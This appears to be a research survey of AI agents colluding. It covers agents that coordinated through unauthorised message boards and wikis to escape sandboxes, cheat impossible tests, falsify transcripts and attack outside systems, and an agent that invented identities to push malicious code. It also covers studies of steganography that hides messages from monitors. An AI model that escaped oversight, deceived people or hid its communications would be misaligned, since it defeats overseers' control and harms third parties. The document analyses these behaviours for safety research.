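OpenAI and METR differ over how far the tampering went. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on separate logs, but OpenAI does not explain the difference. If agents can falsify transcripts, joint monitoring that compares several of them is of little use.

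### Staff saw the pieces separately

No monitor was there to connect the agents' actions, but people at OpenAI had several chances to do so. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and going online when it wasn't allowed to. In June, the staff who responded to the security alert learned of the message board. In July, other signs led responders to the administrator access. Yet according to OpenAI's report, when the company restarted the tests, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was.

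The agents didn't deliberately split up their activity so that each team would see only a harmless part, and some of what the teams saw was alarming by itself. The staff treated the activity first as a network problem and then as a weakness in a server, and fixed what they found. They might have responded differently if they had realised that agents were teaching each other how to get out of their sandboxes. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

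### An outlier or a warning?

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It has good evidence that the tasks mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) have never been solved by a model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join.

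OpenAI has since tested how often its models attack systems outside their task when running with the instructions and software of its production coding product. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate in the research setting.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, regards the incident as a major warning, and METR's report supports that view. Most of the agents on the board joined the attack even though many knew it was out of scope, and they organised themselves within days. Several OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

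These positions conflict less than they seem to. "Outlier" may be a fair description of the attack itself, but not of the unauthorised communication that made it possible. OpenAI's figures explain what triggered the agents' behaviour, but they don't show that those conditions are rare. OpenAI itself says that technical faults and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. The note about the protein file came from an ordinary research task in training, two months before the attack. A hundredfold drop in how often models misbehave might not reduce the danger from a group by as much, because one agent's request for help was enough to start the main board.

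OpenAI's own report is also less reassuring about security than about alignment. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and expects human attackers to use such groups deliberately, with more sophisticated results.

METR's investigation can't settle the disagreement, partly because of its limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had the messages from the main board and transcripts that, by their estimate, cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity there between July 7 and 13. But OpenAI chose the dates, and the seven questions agreed for the investigation did not cover the notes in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's handling of the incident or whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

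OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they couldn't test how it would behave under other conditions. The AI agents that helped them read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

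### Messages on a forgotten wiki

Nine days after the two reports came out, researchers working with the Nightingale Collective published evidence of another board. On collusion.wiki, they describe about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the posts were on a German programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in ten years. The researchers believe these agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

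The agents had to look up information online and answer a timed series of questions, usually five. Between questions they had time to think and search, but they did not know the next question in advance. They could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. On May 24 they found a way to post to the wiki, and at first they left lists of useful links. Activity jumped on June 16, when they began to message each other directly, ask for answers and pool results. They made about 13,000 edits over the next week, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison.

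They also shared ways around their restrictions. On June 20 one agent posted a method for getting past the network limits of its sandbox, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked.

A volunteer moderator had been deleting the posts as spam since early June. On June 19 an agent noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made a backup with a name that would put it near the end of the list. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators. At least here, agents worked against a person who was trying to clean up after them, which the agents on OpenAI's server very rarely did. The agents on this site did not try to hide the messages themselves, which anyone could read.

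Unlike METR, the Nightingale researchers could publish nearly everything the agents wrote to each other but had no access to their chains of thought. Their evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki is indirect. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on June 21, and the agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a brief return in early July. The site had visits from 33 such addresses on June 26.

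If the researchers are right, some people at OpenAI already knew that agents were colluding on a public website when the on-call staff let the other run continue on June 27. Neither of the August reports explicitly mentions the wiki. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that OpenAI knew about the wiki before the Hugging Face attack, kept it out of the outside investigation and should not have been free to decide whether to disclose it. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who has campaigned on AI regulation, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress.

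The wiki makes it less likely that the Hugging Face incident was a freak result of a hacking test, because agents with a harmless task, in what appears to be a separate group, had also found a place to meet and used it to cheat. The wiki doesn't show that such agents would go on to attack anyone. Nightingale's researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or a test. The two groups may well have learned the same behavior from similar training.

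Volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites. On October 5, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Their traffic may also have contributed to a partial outage in May. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. These later findings show how widely the agents operated, but edits and traffic are much weaker evidence of coordination than the messages on the German wiki.

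### Agents that helped their successors

Other developers' models have also been involved in such cases. In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' cybersecurity filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

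One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and other material it had created, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI's summary does not name the model, though Mythos 5 is the more likely one given the overall count. The cooperation was small compared with that on the boards at OpenAI, but it shows that an agent's preparations could affect later runs. A monitor that starts afresh with each run would miss where the later agent's accounts had come from.

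The most serious incident involved much more deception and much less cooperation. An instance of Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused to approve the change.

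This agent hid its purpose from people for much longer than any deception METR found in the Hugging Face case, where hundreds of agents cooperated but mostly did not hide their plans. A plan that combined that kind of cooperation with this agent's deception would be much harder to monitor, but neither report describes one.

UK AISI's own discovery also depended on a side effect. The agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub, and UK AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, and UK AISI had no real-time monitoring of the test.

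As at OpenAI, some of the tasks were faulty. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so faulty tasks can't be the whole explanation. UK AISI is cautious about drawing further conclusions from a few events under unusual conditions. It has not established when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought they were part of the test.

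## Why would separate instances work towards the same end?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a message board where they could agree on what to do. But a board is useful only if agents look for one another and are willing to join in, and nobody had told these agents to do either. At least four things could explain why they did. Copies of one model are alike, so they may make the same choice without communicating. They may face the same situation and respond with the same misbehaviour. Training may have rewarded them for cooperating, or ideas may spread from one agent to the next.

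### Choosing alike without a message

Suppose two people who can't communicate must each name a whole number from 1 to 100, and win a prize only if they name the same one. If both chose at random, they would match once in a hundred tries. People do better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to explain focal points, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A focal point is an option that stands out to everyone for reasons unrelated to the prize.

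Copies of one model should do well at such games, since whatever stands out to one copy will probably stand out to the rest. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city. When matching answers were rewarded, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. Copies also agreed more often than people without a reward for matching, so some of the agreement was just habit. But their agreement rose when matching was rewarded, and the models often wrote in their reasoning about which answer the other player would find obvious. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference.

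Aharon and colleagues compared more than 20 models with people on multiple-choice questions. The models often did as well as people or better, but fell behind when the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose whichever option came first, although the order was random.

Copies make similar choices in ordinary work too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to build a game together, and 18 out of 30 gave their first code branch the same name. In another experiment, agents could write a short story on any subject, and several in different runs called theirs "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

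### Meeting on an unlisted page

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies could use such similarities to break a rule. They based their test on the German wiki where agents had traded answers. Copies of a model all take the same four-question quiz, and each copy's private notes contain the answers to two of the questions. The answers are random numbers, so a copy without one must guess it or find it elsewhere. All the copies can write on a shared wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy has to type a page's exact title to read it.

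The instructions forbid sharing answers or using anyone else's, and they don't mention that the other players are copies. The researchers counted how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17% of possible cases with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128.

Larger groups do better because a copy needs only one other copy to have chosen the same title. Suppose each copy with the answer has an independent 10% chance of having posted it where a searching copy looks. The search then succeeds 10% of the time if one copy has the answer, about 57% if eight do (1 − 0.9^8), and about 97% if 32 do. The real rates rose more slowly, partly because some copies tried titles that hardly any others used. Using a fuller version of this calculation, Tan and colleagues predicted the results for groups of up to 16 copies from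 the behaviour of pairs, usually to within about two percentage points.

Most of the models colluded more in the largest groups than the calculation predicted, because copies also responded to what other copies had written. The researchers tested this with Google's Gemma 3 27B by showing pairs of copies a page from a game with 64 copies. The share of copies that then posted their own answer rose from 20% to 63%.

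In groups of 128, the rate ranged from 13% to 93% across models, mainly because some models posted their answers much more often than others. More capable models did not collude more. In groups of 16, Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in force, but did so in 55% of cases without it. It could therefore find a common page, but it obeyed the rule. Two newer Claude models rarely used the wiki even without the rule. Tan and colleagues tested groups larger than 16 only with fairly small open models, so the results are weak evidence of how large groups of the strongest models would behave.

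### Parts that have to differ

A plan carried out in parts usually requires agents to do different things, and copies are much worse at this kind of coordination. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for giving different answers, two copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing.

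*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure in groups of ten agents that had to adjust their guesses together. In most cases the group guessed too high, overcorrected and guessed too low, then repeated the cycle. The agents often noticed this but didn't take on different roles to stop it.

Agents that communicate can still fail to combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and divided the facts so that the right choice depended on information that only one agent had. Groups of its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models tested did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

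Agents that already have different jobs might coordinate more easily, because their jobs would divide the work for them. The payroll agent that handles backups wouldn't have to work out which part to do. But it would still need a reason to want the staff records exposed, and focal points don't provide one. In the wiki test, the quiz gave every copy the same reason to look for answers.

### The same situation, the same misbehaviour

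Separate instances might share an aim because they are in the same situation. Anderson distinguishes misaligned aims that a system pursues in everything it does from those that depend on context. Many older accounts of dangerous AI describe the first kind, a hidden aim that the system pursues whether it is writing code or answering emails. An agent with the second kind might work honestly until it meets a test it cannot pass, then try very hard to fool the grader, an aim that disappears when the task ends.

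A context-dependent aim can affect many agents at once, which makes it more dangerous than it sounds. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each has an independent 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. About ten will misbehave each day, and staff can deal with them one at a time. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 misbehave whenever a certain feature appears in their shared code base, which happens on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten a day, but there are no incidents for months and then 1,000 on the same day. A safety test that measured only the average rate would give the same result in both cases.

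Anderson calls this kind of event a "sudden turn". It doesn't require agents to wait for a signal to strike, or even to know about each other, so it could happen even if a developer had shown that its model has no lasting hidden aim. Anderson considers correlated failures less risky than deliberate coordination between scheming agents, but thinks developers underestimate them.

Anthropic saw a harmless version of this when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. Each agent tried to get its own jobs through by checking the system about 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to block the system, and the result left them all worse off. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run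 on different models.

Impossible tasks and a shared grader can explain why the Hugging Face agents had the same aim, but not why they worked together to achieve it. Each agent could have tried to fool the grader alone.

### What training rewards

OpenAI believes that training made its agents more likely to cooperate. It trains its leading models to use a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few helpers, give them work and exchange information with them. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from earlier training runs and found that, in rare cases, agents had improvised their own communication channels even when the tool was switched off.

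These channels could begin by accident. One agent would write a note on a shared system, often as a reminder to itself or to test how the system worked. Another would find the note, infer that other agents were around and ask for help in the same place. If the help led to a better score, training reinforced the behaviour. Training changes the model, so every later copy is slightly more inclined to do the same. While agents were using the first message board on OpenAI's package server, OpenAI was training the research model behind most of the attack.

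OpenAI then measured how often agents communicated without permission during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. The overall rate stayed fairly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply. Because serious cases made up only a small part of the total, a developer that tracked only the overall rate would have seen little cause for concern.

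This is good evidence that the behaviour was present before the attack and became more serious, although it comes from a single training run. The evidence that the collaboration tool caused it is weaker. A better test would be to train a comparable model without the tool and see whether it still improvises channels. Anderson points out that Claude agents have also cooperated without permission, and suspects that Anthropic trains its models in a similar way. He would be less worried if this training were the main cause than if models had learned to cooperate as a general strategy for getting better results.

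Training can also reward agents for the kind of cheating they later cooperate on. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run.

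Changes to training can remove such habits too. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. Anthropic left out the training responsible when it trained Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared.

### Ideas that spread between agents

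An agent could also adopt an aim because another agent persuaded it. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that, once adopted, lead an agent to spread them. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them an idea to spread by private message. Some ideas were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans. An automated search had refined the wording to make the ideas spread as well as possible.

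Harmless ideas spread through groups of every model that could do the task properly, but harmful ideas spread less well. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea of AI domination, while Gemini 3 Flash and two other models adopted it. Some of the Gemini agents stopped working on the project, wrote programs to preserve the idea and discussed purging agents that hadn't accepted it. Seriously harmful actions were rare.

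The researchers then tested how far an idea could spread. Agents met in pairs, and the software wiped their working context after each meeting, so an idea survived only if an agent saved it in a file. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction p of its meetings, the idea tends to keep spreading when each agent meets more than 1/p others. Agents that saved an idea among their standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that saved it in an ordinary file passed it on in 17% of meetings, so they would need about six.

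But a short warning about ideas that try to spread themselves made agents almost immune, even after the researchers searched for messages that could get past it. Some warned agents persuaded others to delete the idea. Agents with work to do were also less likely to pass ideas on, often because they got distracted. In a copy of a social network for agents, the researchers could not get an idea to spread by text alone, and they found no evidence of very successful spread on the real network. They concluded that the risk was real but limited for now.

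In the Hugging Face incident, however, goals and ideas do seem to have passed from agent to agent, including between separate test runs. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that the published reports make a strong case for this. One likely reason for the difference is that the ideas on OpenAI's message board were useful. Devotion to whales doesn't help an agent write code, but a note about the grader might help it pass an impossible test. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have used the messages to justify something they were already inclined to do. Warning agents about self-spreading ideas might not stop them from taking a useful tip.

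Agents may also go along with a group without hearing a good argument. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that gave acceptable opinions when asked alone could settle on the opposite opinion as a group. A minority of agents that never changed their minds could trigger the shift, and the others kept the new opinion after the outside pressure stopped. Groups of ChatGPT agents were vulnerable on about 30% of the tested opinion pairs, and groups of Gemini or Gemma agents were vulnerable on about 60% or more. The experiments tested only stated opinions, and agreeing with a group is much easier than carrying out a plan with it.

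### The same model as partner and rival

Copies of one model don't always work together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so the sellers undercut one another until they make almost no profit. They would all earn more if they agreed to keep prices up.

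When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they started colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After it removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but sellers in fierce competition can also end up charging the same price, and Anthropic does not report how far prices rose above cost. The agreement on minimum prices is therefore stronger evidence of collusion than the matching.

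In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The agents soon assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

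Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model and let each run last four hours. With its older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, most runs ended with one agent locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although agents sometimes locked out their rivals first. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide.

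The two experiments suggest that being copies of one model doesn't give agents a common aim. The sellers could all profit from higher prices, but only one of the programmers could finish its task. Similarity can even hinder cooperation. In a repeated game where players earn more if they cooperate, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

The truces aren't entirely reassuring either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language performed best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had assigned. This was a sensible way to end the fight, but the agents put their own agreement above their instructions.

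### Would a more varied group collude less?

A developer could try to prevent collusion by using systems that differ from one another. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could do this even with systems far more capable than humans. He was responding to the view that having advanced AI systems check each other is pointless because they would inevitably collude. He restates his case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

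Drexler argues that collusion becomes fragile when it requires many different systems to take part, especially if some have the job of finding fault with the others. He adds that developers have practical reasons to combine systems this way, since using several different systems and critics also produces more reliable answers. He claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so one that failed doesn't refute him. The Hugging Face agents did collude, but they met few of his conditions.

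| What makes collusion harder, according to Drexler | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| A large number of systems must take part | About 1,200 used the board, but the attack didn't depend on any fixed number |
| One defector can ruin the plan | One agent refused to take part and the attack continued |
| The systems differ in history and aims | Nearly all were copies of one model with similar tasks |
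| Information can flow only through limited channels | OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they could post freely |
| Each system makes a single decision and can observe little of what others do | Many worked for days and read one another's results |

The wiki test supports part of Drexler's argument. When Tan and colleagues mixed two models in a group, the group colluded less than the average of groups containing only one of the models, because the two models preferred different page titles. Two copies of Gemma chose the same title 64% of the time and two copies of Qwen3-8B 30% of the time, but a copy of each matched only about 5% of the time. Mixing three models lowered collusion further. An even mix of two models reduced collusion by 15 percentage points in groups of four but by only six in groups of 16, because each model's copies formed their own community. Larger groups colluded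 more often, since a single match was enough and no defector could undo it.

Using a variety of models also has limits. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models agreed less often than pairs of copies, but still more often than pairs of people. And companies have good reasons to run many copies of whichever model works best.

Other objections concern systems much more capable than today's. *a common sense argument for mutually misaligned agis* describes the idea that better reasoners reason more alike. Poor reasoners make different mistakes, but if two systems have the same goal and face the same situation, there is a best action for both to find. Using different designs might then offer less protection as systems improve. However, this idea gives no reason to expect the systems to have similar goals.

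The strongest objection is that systems needn't have similar goals to cooperate. Suppose two systems each want control of the same resources, and people will switch both off unless they work together. Each would prefer an even chance of winning the resources to no chance. Very capable systems might be able to predict each other well enough to cooperate without trust or an explicit agreement. Giving them exactly opposite goals would remove the incentive, but it is disputed whether developers could do this reliably.

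Drexler answers that capable systems would also understand the danger of being caught. A system that expects a different system to check its work, and can't tell what that system knows, has good reason to be honest. The outcome would then depend on whether the systems could predict each other better than their designers could keep them apart. Experiments on today's models can't settle that. More capable models did not collude more in the wiki test, and extra reasoning didn't help models find focal points. But Anthropic's newest model in the programming conflict was far better than the older ones at reaching agreements with its rivals.

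### Do rogue groups become more ambitious?

Anderson thinks groups of misaligned agents will tend to have more ambitious aims than the agents that form them. He argues that an agent can often achieve a modest aim alone, but needs more computing power, more access and therefore more help to achieve an ambitious one. Agents that want more influence also have more reason to spread their aims inside a group. If developers keep shutting such groups down, the ones that survive will be the most persistent and hardest to notice.

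The Hugging Face agents do not fully fit the first part of this argument. They looked for help after getting stuck, as Anderson expects, but they were stuck because their tasks were impossible, and passing a test is not a very ambitious goal. Anderson expects the pattern to become clearer as models improve, because fewer ordinary tasks will be too hard for them. But faulty tasks could still lead models of any capability to form groups with modest aims.

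There is less evidence that a group's aims become more ambitious after it forms. Anderson calls this part of his argument more speculative and acknowledges that OpenAI's agents stayed focused on their test. In an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas often became vaguer and more acceptable as they passed through a chain of agents. For example, a message about AI domination could turn into an offer to write some monitoring scripts. These agents had no task that bolder ideas would have helped with, so the experiment doesn't rule out aims becoming more ambitious when that would be useful.

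The survival argument has some support, since agents created a new message board after OpenAI had erased the first. But a group could keep re-forming without any larger ambition, just because its members keep meeting the same impossible test. In that case, repairing the test might do more good than deleting their messages.

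## Can AI instances communicate in messages that look innocent?

In experiments, some AI models have learned to pass a secret to a partner in messages that a monitor read and approved. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not need to do this, because they wrote to each other in plain language. Agents that expected someone to read their messages would face a harder problem, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s.

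In 1983 the American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem of hidden communication with a story about two prisoners. They want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only by letter, and the warden reads everything they write. If he finds any sign of a hidden message, he will move them to a high-security prison. The prisoners therefore need steganography, which means hiding the plan in letters that look ordinary.

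Steganography is more worrying than encryption, private jargon or unmonitored channels because it could work even when a monitor reads every word. Encryption conceals what a message means, but the scrambled characters show that the prisoners have a secret, and the warden can punish them for that alone. People who work together develop jargon that outsiders can't follow, and so did the agents that attacked Hugging Face. This jargon isn't disguised as anything else, so a monitor can at least flag messages it can't interpret. If agents write openly in a place that nobody checks, the remedy is to start checking it.

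### When the text gives nothing away

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test. The warden has a letter and must decide whether it is ordinary or hides a message. Let C(x) be the probability that an ordinary letter has the exact text x, and S(x) the probability that a letter with a hidden message has that text. A scheme is ε-secure if

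D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x)/S(x)] ≤ ε

The sum is called the relative entropy. It takes the ratio of each possible text's probability in an ordinary letter to its probability in a letter that hides something, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over ordinary letters. It is zero only if every text is equally likely in both kinds of letter.

Suppose ordinary letters and letters with hidden messages differ only in length. Half of the ordinary letters run to a second page, and three-quarters of the letters with hidden messages do. The relative entropy is then about 0.21 bits. If the warden flags every long letter, he catches 75% of the hidden messages but flags 50% of the ordinary letters. Small differences can add up over many letters, so he does better once he has 20 from each prisoner. If he flags anyone who has written at least 13 long ones, he catches about 90% of the prisoners hiding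 messages and wrongly accuses about 13% of the others.

At ε = 0, every text is equally likely among hidden messages and among ordinary letters. Any test of the text amounts to a list of texts that the warden will flag, so he flags the same share of each kind. If he catches 30% of the hidden messages, he also flags 30% of the ordinary letters, which is no better than picking letters at random. Cachin also proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss at least a fraction 2^−ε of the hidden messages, which is at least half of them when ε is 1 and all of them when ε is 0.

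This result assumes that the warden only reads the letters and never changes them. It also assumes that he knows how the scheme works and how likely each text is, but not the secret key that the prisoners share. Finally, it assumes that he judges the text without considering what the prisoners do after reading it. Cachin warns that the result is only as reliable as its model of ordinary letters. If ordinary letters were random strings of characters, encrypted letters would look just like them, but no real warden would allow prisoners to exchange random strings.

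Nobody can list the probability of every letter a person might write, but doing this for a language model is much more practical because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Researchers have used these probabilities to build schemes that are perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, at least when the ordinary text also comes from a known model. The prisoners also had a secret key, which is harder for AI instances to obtain because two agents that have never communicated would have to settle on a scheme and a key without discussing either.

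### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) began the systematic study of this problem in language models with *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. They define secret collusion as agents using steganography to hide their cooperation from oversight, and argue that it could arise without any wish to deceive. Suppose training gives an agent 10 points for honest work and 15 for work done with forbidden help, but takes away 8 if a monitor notices the help. Open collusion then earns 7 points, while secret collusion earns the full 15. Training would favour secret collusion even though its designers had tried to punish collusion.

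Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills that steganography requires. GPT-4 was clearly ahead of the older models but still limited. Two copies that could not consult each other chose the same simple scheme about 56% of the time and the same complex scheme about 16%. A sender and a receiver got a message past an overseer in about 26% of attempts. They concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of that time, but that abilities were rising quickly.

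In a more troubling case study, they gave GPT-4 confidential information about a company, told it not to share this, and had a user ask for investment advice. The model refused until the user supplied some shared knowledge that the overseer supposedly lacked, which gave the model a way to pass on the information unnoticed. It then did so despite its instructions. This was a single staged scenario in which the recipient was a person, but it suggests that a refusal can depend on whether the model expects someone to notice.

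By June 2026, agents with tools could carry out sophisticated schemes for hiding messages, according to *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The main obstacle had become getting separate agents to choose compatible schemes. Without tools, models seem less capable. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes current models' abilities as nascent, citing *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues).

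In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models an ordinary question, a private message and a rule for hiding the message in the answer. The models wrote 7,200 answers in total, and each then tried to recover the messages from its own answers. A separate program also searched the answers, so the researchers could tell whether the sender or the reader had failed.

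Hiding messages and reading them were quite different skills. The program found 168 messages that the sender had hidden successfully and the reader had missed. When all three models read the same 158 answers, which used one kind of hidden pattern, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Most of those answers came from Gemini, which may have given it an advantage. Extra instructions raised Claude Haiku's correct readings from five to 57 on a separate set of 72 answers, so its main difficulty was knowing how to look.

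Even when Gemini succeeded, it seems to have been partly guessing a likely message. In 58 cases, Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message and asked Gemini to read it again. It returned the old message 44 times and the new one only four times. An agent that guesses like this could easily get an unusual instruction wrong.

However, 28% of Gemini's answers contained the message in a pattern its instructions had not specified, compared with 1% or less for the other two models. Gemini could usually read these patterns too. A monitor that looked only for the pattern in the instructions would have missed these messages.

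### Learning to leak a secret

The models in that test received a rule for hiding messages, and nobody was trying to stop them. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) removed the rule and added a monitor to test whether two agents with no code and no private channel could develop a way to communicate just by working together.

In the main experiment, a security company's agent writes updates about a public report, and a customer's agent must choose which of four network connections to block. Only the sender knows which connection is malicious, and it is told to keep this confidential and include nothing the report doesn't support. A monitor reads each update alongside the report and blocks anything that appears to disclose the secret, including coded messages. After each round, both agents learn whether the customer's agent blocked the right connection. The team scores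 only when it did, so the agents have a reason to share the secret despite the sender's instructions.

Each sender played ten games of 60 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol was both the receiver and the monitor in every game. The table gives the results of the final checks. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and a blocked update counts as a wrong answer.

| Sender | Updates that passed the monitor | Correct choices by the receiver |
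|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% |

The Sol and Terra pairs communicated almost perfectly. Luna's updates passed the monitor but didn't help the receiver. Opus succeeded in three of its ten games. Sonnet rarely got an update past the monitor.

Two further checks show that the secret was in the wording. When the researchers replaced Sol's updates with ones it had written for a different connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 cases. When they gave the original updates to a receiver with no history of working with the sender, it was right only 26% of the time. The monitor had no such history either, so it could have correctly judged every update to be a faithful summary of the report and still let the secret through.

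The results don't establish that the sender meant to leak anything. In a simpler version, where the sender picked from four ready-made summaries, clearing the sender's memory throughout the game lowered accuracy but left it above chance. Even without memory, the sender tended to use particular summaries for particular secrets. Clearing the receiver's memory brought accuracy close to chance. Part of what looks like a secret agreement may therefore be the receiver learning the sender's habits, though the leak is just as serious for someone who needs to protect the secret.

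The experiment also made things easy for the agents. They had a strong incentive, immediate feedback and only four possible secrets, so each update had to carry just two bits. At that rate, spelling out a 100-letter sentence would take over 200 updates, unless the agents compressed it. But agents that already had a plan might need only a signal to start it, which two bits would be enough to send.

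Feedback also mattered. When Dineen and colleagues continued the simpler version of the game without telling the agents whether they had succeeded, accuracy stayed roughly the same. Pairs that kept getting feedback finished about 29 percentage points higher. Ordinary teamwork often provides this feedback, since agents can usually tell whether a joint task worked. But a secret plan that agents could attempt only once would give them little chance to practise.

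### Judging a message by its effect

A monitor that can't detect a hidden message in text may still detect the message's effects. Prisoners who plan an escape in secret letters, for example, must act on the letters to escape. Anwar and colleagues use this idea to define steganography in terms of decisions. Their definition involves a receiver, which may have a method for decoding the hidden content, and a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability without that method. An auditor gives both the same task with and without the message.

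Let I be the improvement in performance that the message brings. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

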